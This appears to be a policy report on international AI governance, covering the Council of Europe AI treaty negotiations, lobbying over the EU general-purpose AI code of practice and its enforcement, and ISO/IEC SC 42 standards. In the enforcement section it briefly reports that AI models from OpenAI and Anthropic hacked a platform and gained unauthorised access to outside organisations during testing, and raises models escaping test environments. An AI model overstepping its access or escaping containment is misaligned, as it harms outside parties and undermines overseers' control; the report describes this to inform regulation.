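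The pressure to exempt national security came from the European side. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses but did not explicitly exempt national security. EU governments insisted that national security was their own responsibility under the EU's founding treaties, and the final Act exempts it. They then did not give the Commission a mandate to cover national security in the Council of Europe's treaty. The Commission held to that position, and the United States eventually accepted it.

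This account is fairly reliable, because Hoxtell's civil society interviewee described the American position the same way the government participant did. Civil society groups had opposed the United States over private companies and had little reason to flatter it.

The exemption in Article 3(2) applies on the understanding that states conduct their security activities consistently with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for their democratic institutions. Hoxtell counts this wording as a success for civil society. Every version of the clause in the December 2023 draft referred to international law, so the idea had wide support by then. The EU was the exemption's main sponsor and is the only party to have ratified the treaty.

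Governments on both sides also resisted strict rules on research and development because they feared the rules would stifle innovation. Article 3(3) excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### A drafting group for governments only

According to the Explanatory Report, the committee's observers included 68 civil society and industry representatives. They could attend the plenary sessions but not the drafting group that negotiated the wording, which observer states could attend. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society observer, criticises this difference in *The CoE Convention on AI*. The United States, which was not a member of the Council of Europe, had access to negotiations that were closed to European human rights organisations.

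Accounts differ over who wanted the closed group. Statewatch quotes a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the United States requested it so that countries' positions would not become public. According to Euractiv's anonymous sources, the committee never formally decided the matter, but the secretariat, under pressure from Washington, recorded the American proposal in the minutes as a decision.

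Hoxtell's interviewees described wider support for a closed group. The Commission at first favoured an open process but relented after some EU members sided with the United States and the United Kingdom. Officials said a closed group would work faster and allow franker discussion, because positions had been leaking. The two accounts are compatible if the United States made the proposal and other governments welcomed it. The claim that Washington put pressure on the secretariat is less certain because it comes only from anonymous sources in a press report.

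Closed negotiations were also normal for the Council of Europe. Stoyanova recounts that in 1965 its governments refused the Parliamentary Assembly's request to publish the preparatory papers of Council treaties. They agreed instead to publish explanatory reports that would not reveal what each delegation had argued. In February 2023 the Chair of the AI committee complained about leaks and said that delegates needed to be able to take positions "without being quoted in public".

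Civil society groups received drafts for comment but had little time to respond. They often repeated their comments in plenary to make sure governments noticed them. In July 2023, days before the consolidated draft appeared, a joint statement published by the Swiss digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft (2023) urged the committee not to reduce rights in existing treaties to "mere principles". The consolidated draft then replaced most specific individual rights with general duties on states. Even so, officials told Hoxtell that the groups' arguments had affected the treaty and especially the Explanatory Report.

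### How far the record shows influence

Stoyanova considers it hard to document the influence of individual states. The public papers from the committee's ten plenary sessions do not show what each government argued. When she asked the secretariat for more, it replied in April 2025 that the preparatory works, including states' positions, were not public. The December 2023 draft lists rival options without naming their sponsors.

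In the July 2023 draft, asterisks mark the provisions that the Chair wrote with the secretariat's help and that the committee had not yet discussed, including the articles on scope and procedural safeguards. The first written versions of these articles to omit private actors and human review, respectively, were therefore the Chair's proposals. The Chair may have been responding to the United States, to several governments or to a general sense of what the committee would accept.

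The evidence of American influence is strongest on the treatment of private companies. Interviewees on different sides agreed about what the United States wanted, and the press had already reported the American threat not to sign when the committee chose its final wording. The Commission wanted a different clause, and the two available comparisons, the AI Act and the Parliamentary Assembly's position, both include private companies. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* reports that the Assembly approved the draft unanimously in April 2024 but regretted the imbalance between the public and private sectors.

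Companies might not have been covered by default even if the United States had stayed away. The United Kingdom held a similar position and had a vote. Many EU governments would probably still have wanted a text that countries outside Europe could accept, and Canada and Japan would still have asked for flexibility. The American position probably decided the outcome because it forced a choice between a stricter treaty and one that more countries would join, and enough voting members preferred the latter.

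The evidence is much weaker for the loss of human review. Japan objected to human review in writing ten months before it was dropped, but the Chair kept it in the January 2023 draft after receiving Japan's comments. It was dropped only after the first reading, and there is no public record of who said what at that reading. The choice of a framework convention also made specific individual rights less likely from the start. Japan may have contributed to the change, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much.

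### Who has joined

In October 2026 the treaty was not yet in force, despite claims that it was. The EU was the only one of its 21 signatories to have ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needed four more, including at least three from member states.

The signatories include 15 of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Türkiye, which had asked for a more detailed draft, is one of the four that have not signed. The Explanatory Report names 11 observer states that joined the negotiations. Five of them (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) have signed but not ratified. The other six (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru) have not signed.

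These numbers do not yet show whether the compromise on companies was worthwhile. Canada and Japan signed only in February 2025 and Uruguay that September, so they may still ratify. But Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration, which rescinded the executive order on AI that had guided the American negotiators. European states can bring the treaty into force without these four countries, but it would then apply mostly in Europe.

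States that do not ratify will have less say in how the treaty develops. Once it is in force, a Conference of the Parties, made up only of states and organisations that have joined, will oversee it and can consider amendments. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year, which gives the first parties considerable influence over how closely they examine one another. However, Hoxtell reports that the Council of Europe planned a standing committee on AI that could make recommendations to the conference and reopen negotiations. Existing observers would keep their place in the committee, so the United States could help revise the treaty without having joined it.

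## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The EU's code of practice gives developers of general-purpose AI models a ready-made way to comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between October 2024 and July 2025. Developers could comment on the drafts and meet the experts, but no developer could veto a clause. Meta took part and then refused to sign. Google and Microsoft also lobbied for weaker wording but signed the whole code.

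### What the code adds to the Act

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the businesses that build on it, publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

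The Act leaves out most of the practical detail. For example, it requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The code supplies this detail until harmonised standards for general-purpose models exist. It has three chapters (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

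### Independent drafters

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, put the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs in charge of four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) drew on nearly 430 responses to a consultation. The chairs published it in November 2024 and gave participants two weeks to comment. A second draft followed in December and a third in March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

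Independent chairs drafted the code and could keep a clause over a company's objection, so a reluctant company lacked the veto it would have in a body that works by consensus. But the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to approve the text, so companies could lobby them as well. Google and Microsoft sent papers to member states.

Companies also had leverage because the code was voluntary. In the opinion piece *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue that some people in the EU judged the code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, which let those companies dilute it by threatening not to sign. Nemitz was a senior Commission official until 2025.

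### Unequal access

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, used interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers to examine who had access to the chairs. More than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest in taking part, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations.

Most non-committing participants could attend only plenary sessions and working-group meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted the chairs to answer. During the meetings they could not type comments or unmute themselves, and the deadline to request a speaking slot sometimes passed before they had seen the document under discussion.

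Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited. According to insiders, the AI Office had promised to share the minutes with other participants but did not. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

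Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected the charge of "structural favouring", telling Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops, but these had a legitimate purpose, because providers know which tests are feasible and would have to carry them out. The Act also gives providers the leading role among outside participants. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all. Google, by contrast, complained that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers.

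The consultants who helped the AI Office run the process also had ties to the companies. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another consultant, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft as members. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory offers no evidence that the consultants distorted any comments, and a conflict-of-interest expert it consulted said such ties do not automatically create a conflict.

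### How four provisions changed

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks | Six named risks, including large-scale discrimination | Four named risks, plus a duty to look for others | Weaker on discrimination |
| Outside evaluation | Independent experts assess risks and mitigations | Independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions | Clearer but narrower |
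| Reporting | Measures on safety reports and serious incidents | Deadlines for both | Clearer |
| Copyright | Checks on datasets from third parties; complaints contact encouraged | No checks on those datasets; complaints contact required | Weaker on datasets, stronger on complaints |

Providers of the most advanced models must assess every systemic risk that the code names. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists six in the first draft: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

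The second draft kept discrimination among the risks that providers had to assess, which it separated from risks they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft then argued, in identical words, that assessing discrimination should be optional. The third draft made it optional unless the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

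Both conditions, however, come from the Act's own definition of systemic risk. This helps the companies' case, since a small model can discriminate as easily as a large one. But one of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of systemic risk, so the drafters could have defended either choice.

The final text names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research became part of loss of control. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights, so they cannot ignore discrimination altogether, but they now decide for themselves whether to assess it in full.

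The code's first draft had a separate measure on independent expert assessment of risks and mitigations. Companies resisted it, though a non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that they resisted far more strongly on copyright.

The final text requires that independent evaluators test a model before its release, in addition to the provider's own tests. A provider can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if an early and genuine search finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. These rules are more precise than a general call for expert assessment, but they focus on testing the model and let providers avoid outside testing of many routine upgrades.

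The provision is also the best evidence for the complaint that the code goes beyond the Act. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not require them to use outside evaluators. A recital mentions independent external testing only as one possibility.

**Reporting.** The first draft covered safety reports, serious incidents and notifications to the AI Office, but its chairs acknowledged that it was light in detail. The final text sets deadlines for reporting incidents that depend on the harm. A signatory must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within fifteen. It must also give the AI Office a report on a new model's risks by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later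 if it provides an interim report.

These deadlines make the Act's vague duty easier to enforce. The public gains less, because signatories must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The first draft of the code required signatories to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before using another company's dataset. Google and Microsoft complained that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft asked only for reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information about such datasets, and the final text dropped the requirement.

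Other copyright provisions regained strength in the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the third draft replaced a ban on infringing uses of a model with reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output. The final text requires "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against such output, and signatories must forbid infringing uses in their terms. They must also give rights-holders a contact for complaints, which the first draft had only encouraged. The duty to obey robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which parts of a website to avoid, remained from the first draft to the last.

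Authors wanted a list of the works that companies had used for training, but the code does not provide one. Without a list, they cannot tell whether a company respected their refusal to let it train on their works.

The chairs of the first draft planned to attach key performance indicators to the code's measures so that providers would know what counted as compliance, but the final text has none. This gives providers more room to interpret their commitments and the AI Office less to check them against, though fixed indicators might have quickly become outdated.

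The third draft of the code had two commitments for all providers and another 16 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The final text has 12 in total, partly because the drafters merged several, so the number of commitments is a poor guide to the code's strength.

### Did companies dilute the code?

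Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that large technology companies had successfully lobbied for a much weaker code. The drafts support this on two points, since companies asked for discrimination to have a lower status and for lighter checks on datasets, and both changes followed. The identical wording in the Google and Microsoft papers also shows that the two competitors coordinated their requests.

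But it does not show that the requests caused the changes. The chairs received comments from hundreds of organisations and may have found the companies' legal argument about discrimination persuasive. Corporate Europe Observatory published its findings before the final text existed, so they do not cover the firmer rules on infringing output and complaints.

The companies argued that the code went beyond the Act. Their argument had merit for outside evaluation, and it was at least plausible for dataset checks because the Act requires a copyright policy without specifying its contents. It is weaker for risk assessment and incident reporting, which the Act explicitly requires. Lobbying may have weakened the code and still left it more demanding than the Act.

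The last changes are the hardest to explain because the chairs worked in private for more than three months after participants sent their final comments at the end of March 2025. Nemitz and Oueslati say that during this time the Commission held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and gave them exclusive access to the latest text. The requirement to check datasets also disappeared in this period, but there is no public record of who asked for that.

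### The letter from the US government

The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. Kroet reports that the Commission confirmed receiving the letter. According to press reports from late April 2025, the Mission called the code excessively burdensome and urged the Commission to pause the Act's implementation.

Only model providers can sign the code, so it could never bind the US government, which was trying to shape it while defending companies that the Act would bind. The letter became public about six weeks after the third draft, so it is unlikely to explain the changes in that draft, but earlier American pressure might. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris AI summit that excessive regulation could kill the technology, and President Trump threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies.

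The US government wanted a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, but the Commission did not grant one. The code came out in July 2025, the Act's rules for these models took effect that August, and enforcement began a year later as planned. The EU did postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems, but European companies had also asked for a delay.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US government also accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

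### Who asked for changes and who signed

| Participant | Known position during drafting | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Wanted discrimination to be optional and lighter copyright duties; cast doubt on signing | Signed all three chapters |
| Microsoft | Made the same requests on discrimination and copyright | Signed all three chapters |
| Meta | Called the second draft "regulatory overreach"; said it would not sign without significant changes | Did not sign |
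| xAI | Objected to the copyright provisions when it announced its decision | Signed safety and security only |
| US government | Called the code too burdensome; wanted the Act paused | Could not sign |

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The list has changed since August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories.

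Besides Meta, the AI Office invited Apple, Hugging Face, SoftBank and the Finnish company Silo AI to the provider workshops, and none of them is on the list of signatories. Some may have had little reason to sign, since the code is useful only to companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU. Meta's refusal matters more because the company develops some of the most capable models and had made its objections public.

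No public evidence links a change in the code to Meta's refusal to sign, because the drafters are not known to have granted any request from Meta that the signatories did not share. Meta's confidential paper described the second draft as a threat to AI innovation in the EU, and Google and Microsoft made much the same argument. The drafters made their best-documented concession, on discrimination, to two companies that later signed.

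The companies' public statements in July 2025 were also similar. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that departures from EU copyright law and requirements that exposed trade secrets could hold back European AI. xAI called the copyright provisions overreach. The companies seem to have disagreed more about whether signing was still worthwhile than about the code's faults.

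Exposure to copyright claims does not explain the difference either. Authors were suing Meta over its use of pirated books, but they were also suing Anthropic and OpenAI, which both signed.

Meta may still have influenced the code. Its requests in the workshops are not public, and the possibility that it would refuse to sign may have strengthened Google's and Microsoft's case. It is also unclear when Meta decided to refuse. Nemitz and Oueslati say that it announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory says that Meta would refuse unless there were significant changes. The timing matters because the drafters had more reason to make concessions to a company that might still be persuaded.

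Google was in a similar position at that point, because it had also cast doubt on signing. The leverage therefore came from uncertainty about who would sign. Every large developer had some leverage until July 2025, and a company that had always planned to sign could bargain as effectively as one that never would.

### What refusal costs Meta

The Act still binds Meta, so the company must prove compliance by means other than signing the code. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a provider that has not signed compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. Where the drafters weakened a measure, Meta therefore has less to match, even though it made no commitment in return.

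Meta can use its own safety framework, like those companies promised at the AI summits, but it has to persuade the AI Office that the framework is sufficient. Bertuzzi reported in August 2025 that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. xAI has a lighter burden than Meta because it must prove compliance separately only for transparency and copyright.

By not signing the code, Meta also loses a say in how the AI Office applies it. Signatories belong to a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that coordinates guidance and discusses technical developments. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model developers see EU launch task force* that it first met in January 2026. A company that doesn't sign the code has no seat in the task force, whereas a state that stays out of the Council of Europe's treaty may keep its seat in the committee that can reopen the treaty's text.

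Open-sourcing its models would not exempt Meta from the Act's strictest duties. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation rules, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Meta's first Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, was closed in any case.

Nemitz and Oueslati suggest that American courts could also treat a refusal to follow the code as evidence of negligence, though this remains a prediction. They also point out that the Commission can give the code general validity across the EU, which would make it the official benchmark even for companies that never signed. This option weakens a company's threat not to sign, but the Commission has so far relied on signatures.

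### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had to follow the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) explains that the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and may use these powers if the discussions are not enough.

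The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, infers from the requests that the office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, the chapters already serve as the benchmark for non-signatories, including Meta.

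Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission targeted companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered its informal questions. It also sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release.

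The Commission did not name the recipients of its requests, and Meta did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether it was one of them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission did not send requests to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. Signatories meet the AI Office regularly in the task force, so they may be less likely to receive a formal request, but no published list of recipients confirms this.

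Companies that signed the code still faced questions about accidents. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked a platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had signed the full code. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked them in November how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices.

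Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. If it does not, the code may not cover them either, because its legal effect comes from the Act.

By late November the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further, with model evaluations, fines and market withdrawals if necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what providers report about, for example, computing power and test results, because the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations.

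## AI standards at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC have no enforcement body like the EU's AI Office. They cannot fine a company for ignoring a standard, and a country that votes for one need not adopt it. Their joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, had published 40 documents by September 2025 and was working on 61 more, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems but not how safe or accurate those systems must be.

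### Members and officers

SC 42's members are *national bodies*, the organisations that represent countries in ISO and IEC. In September 2025 SC 42 had 49 participating members, which must vote and contribute to meetings, and 26 observing members, which may attend and comment. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members.

National bodies can be public or private. China's is a state agency, the Standardization Administration of China, while the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit organisation. ANSI relies on advisory groups to work out American positions. ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025) lists INCITS, a standards organisation run by a trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, as the administrator of the groups on data centres and IT governance. INCITS also administers the group for SC 42, so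 an industry body hosts the process that produces the American vote on an AI standard.

ANSI also runs SC 42's secretariat and, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), manages the parent committee on information technology, JTC 1. SC 42's chair, Wael William Diab, is an American who has held the post since the committee began, and ISO lists his term as ending in late 2027. The other posts are more widely spread.

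| Country | Posts in SC 42, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | Chair; committee manager; head of the data group; joint head of the group on financial systems |
| Ireland | Heads of the groups on foundational standards and trustworthiness; secretary for trustworthiness; joint head of the group on financial systems |
| Japan | Head and secretary of the group on use cases; head of the health group |
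| United Kingdom | Both heads of the testing group |
| China | Head of the group on computational approaches |
| Australia, France, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | One post each, in groups shared with other committees |

Under the Directives, the procedural rules from ISO/IEC (2026), the chair has no vote, and the chair, the secretariat and the heads of working groups must set national positions aside. But these officers still influence procedure, since the secretariat proposes how to handle comments on a draft and the chair judges whether the members agree. If two participating members dispute the proposal, the committee must discuss the draft at a meeting. The rules also encourage secretariats to consider chairs from other countries, which ANSI has not done here.

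Organisations without a vote can join the work as liaisons. They include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the OECD and MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Most of them may send experts to the working groups, and the committee must treat their comments as it would a country's. Civil society observers had no such access to the group that drafted the Council of Europe's treaty.

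### From proposal to published standard

A project normally passes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, liaison or other authorised proposer suggests a standard | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour, and at least five of them nominate experts |
| Working draft | Experts write the text | The working group reaches consensus |
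| Committee draft | National bodies comment, usually for eight weeks | The chair finds consensus among the participating members |
| Enquiry draft | All ISO and IEC national bodies may vote, for 12 weeks | At least two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
| Final draft | National bodies vote again, for six weeks, if the text has changed technically | The same two thresholds |
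| Publication | ISO and IEC issue the standard | None |

The Directives define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must also try to consider everyone's views and settle conflicting arguments. Its leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. They must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, but they can proceed if they fail, and the objector can appeal. If the chair doubts that there is consensus on a revised committee draft, approval by two-thirds of the participating members voting may be enough.

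Open disagreement at plenary meetings appears to be rare. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records 34 decisions as unanimous unless marked otherwise. Most arguments over wording take place in the working groups, so the resolutions provide little information about them.

At the enquiry stage, the numerical thresholds replace consensus. If all 49 participating members voted and no other country did, it would take 13 votes against to defeat a draft. The United States or China would therefore need 12 allies to defeat one, while a single member can block a decision at the WTO. Abstentions do not count, so they give each opposing vote more weight. If 20 of the 49 abstained, eight votes against would be enough. Negative votes count only if the country gives technical reasons.

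National bodies may adopt a published standard but don't have to. A country can therefore help write a standard, vote for it and then ignore it, or vote against a standard and adopt it later. Underdal's law should apply less strongly here than in a treaty negotiation, because a reluctant country cannot veto the text and has no obligation if it passes. The country still has some reason to want a mild standard, since regulators, customers and trade law may give the text weight.

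### Who writes the drafts

More than 800 experts work on SC 42's projects. National bodies appoint them, but they act in a personal capacity and need not defend their country's position. The committee publishes its officers' nationalities but no breakdown of its experts by employer.

The best evidence on who has influence comes from *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi. They interviewed 50 people about international standards for advanced AI, using bias in large language models as a test case. Some interviewees wrote standards at bodies like ISO, some worked for rival organisations such as business consortia, and others used standards in government or companies. The study included outsiders because standards-writers have an interest in favouring their own institutions. ISO funded the research through a grant, though the findings are often critical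 of its process. Because the sample was chosen for variety, it shows which views exist but not how common they are, and findings about bias may not hold for other risks.

Interviewees praised the range of countries in SC 42, and one called its AI work the most diverse standards process they had worked on. But they thought that civil society groups, smaller companies and countries in the Global South had too little influence. Taking part requires time and money, and one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Richer countries sent larger delegations and spoke more, while members from the Global South often abstained. Under the voting rules, those abstentions give more power to the countries that vote.

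Several interviewees said that some large technology companies had considerable influence. These companies can pay people to work on standards full time, and some have experts on several national committees. One company can therefore help shape the positions of several countries, each with its own vote. Voting by country limits the power of any one government but does not limit a multinational company in the same way.

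Other developers had hardly taken part. Interviewees said OpenAI was largely absent because it had no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn the procedures. OpenAI and similar companies preferred faster organisations, such as industry consortia, whose guidance often serves the same purpose as a standard.

### American and Chinese aims

The Biden and Trump administrations have both published general aims for standards. In 2023 the Biden administration's National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology backed private-sector leadership and more American participation in international bodies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more openly political, and calls on officials to use the American position in standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence.

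China's targets are more numerical. A 2021 national plan aimed to convert more than 85% of international standards into Chinese ones by 2025. In 2024 the industry ministry and three other agencies set a goal of taking part in more than 20 international AI standards by 2026. A target like this rewards officials for getting Chinese experts into projects, whatever the resulting standards require.

The American preference for texts that leave room for innovation fits a management standard more easily than a fixed limit on what a model may do, though neither the United States nor China has said it wants weak standards. China leads the working group on computational approaches, which covers topics such as the efficiency of model training, so its formal role is further from the standards on risk and trustworthiness. Chinese experts can still join the other groups, and China has one vote, like every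 other voting member.

Both countries still take part in the committee despite their political rivalry. InDiplomacy (2026) lists them among more than 35 countries represented at the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore. China has also issued an identical version of ISO/IEC 42001 as a recommended national standard, which Chinese companies are free to ignore. A country can therefore adopt a standard without committing its companies to follow it.

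### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management standard for AI in October 2019, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). In April 2020 the committee approved a study justifying the standard, and that October it approved the project itself. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023.

ISO/IEC (2021) describe a management system as the parts of an organisation that work together to set policies and objectives, along with the processes for achieving them. ISO 9001 covers management systems for quality, and ISO/IEC 27001 covers those for information security. To meet ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep records. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the system and correct any failures found. An annex lists 38 controls in nine groups, on subjects such as data, the development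 of AI systems and information for users.

| Subject | What the standard fixes | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | It must document what the management system covers | Which departments and AI systems to include |
| Risk | It must assess risks against documented criteria and repeat the assessment | How much risk is acceptable |
| Controls | It must compare its measures with the list and justify what it includes and leaves out | Which listed controls apply, and whether to add others |
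| Effects on people | It must assess possible consequences for individuals and society | Which consequences would stop a release |
| Testing | Where the control on testing applies, it must document its methods and criteria | Which tests to use and what counts as passing |

Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. One refuses to release a version that shortlists women at less than 95% of the rate for men, and the other accepts 80%. Both could get a certificate if they had assessed the risk, given their reasons and followed their own procedures. The auditor would check how each company reached and applied its limit, but would not judge which limit was better.

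The certificate still has some value. A company that ignores its own limit fails the audit, and customers and regulators can challenge its written reasons. Independent certification bodies carry out the audits. Since July 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for these bodies, because auditors need to understand AI to judge whether a company's reasoning is serious. Another companion, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on assessing a system's effects on people.

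### Why there are no performance thresholds

The most direct explanation for the lack of performance thresholds is the type of document. ISO 9001, the management standard for quality, does not specify how long a washing machine must last, and a management standard for AI that applies to hospitals, banks and chatbot developers could hardly set one error rate for all of them. ISO and IEC also require management standards to share a common structure, and departing from it takes a special procedure. SC 42 made performance thresholds very unlikely when it chose this type in 2020, before the experts had written a working draft.

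This doesn't explain why SC 42 has not put thresholds in other standards. IEC standards for household appliances, for example, limit how hot certain parts may become. A similar limit for AI would need an agreed test, and tests for general-purpose models are still immature. SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists criteria and a methodology for evaluating trustworthy AI only as ideas for future work. InDiplomacy reports that in April 2026 Singapore proposed a standard on benchmarking generative AI and red teaming it, which means deliberately trying to make it fail.

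Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees gave reasons why better tests may take a long time. A classifier that sorts job applications has a limited set of outputs, so researchers can compare its results across groups, but a language model produces free text for many purposes, and its developer updates it often. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop, and by then the model that prompted the work may be obsolete. Including more people can slow the work further, because newcomers sometimes reopen nearly settled questions.

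Even with better measurement, somebody would still have to choose the pass mark. Methods for measuring the performance of classifiers are fairly mature, and SC 42 has published a specification on them, but it does not set a minimum score. Fairness is an example of why setting one is difficult. Under the American four-fifths rule, a protected group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. One interviewee said that a standard following this rule would be illegal to apply in the United Kingdom. The committee's report on bias avoids much of this conflict by treating bias as a kind of inaccuracy, which leaves the moral question to others.

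The remaining explanation is vested interests. Companies benefit from a standard that lets them set their own limits, and the Oxford interviews suggest that some had the staff and access to press for one. But no public record shows that a company or government removed a proposed threshold from ISO/IEC 42001. Such a record would be hard to find because working groups circulate their papers internally and, as Roberts and Ziosi note, little public data exists on who proposes or drafts standards. OpenAI's absence also complicates this explanation, since developers of the most capable models would have had a strong reason to resist limits on those models.

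The type of document is enough to explain why ISO/IEC 42001 has no pass marks. Immature testing and disagreement about values better explain why no companion standard sets them. If vested interests mattered, they most likely did so earlier, by influencing which projects national bodies proposed and supported. The case that American or Chinese officials made the text less strict is weaker still, since either country would have needed allies to win a vote and the public record shows no attempt by either to remove a stricter requirement.

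### Do voluntary standards spread because nobody is forced?

Defenders of this system argue that its voluntary nature is a strength. A government can take part without a fight over ratification, and a company can try a standard before a regulator demands it. This may help explain why 75 countries belong to SC 42, including rivals that would struggle to agree on a binding treaty. Regulators can also adopt the agreed terms and procedures later.

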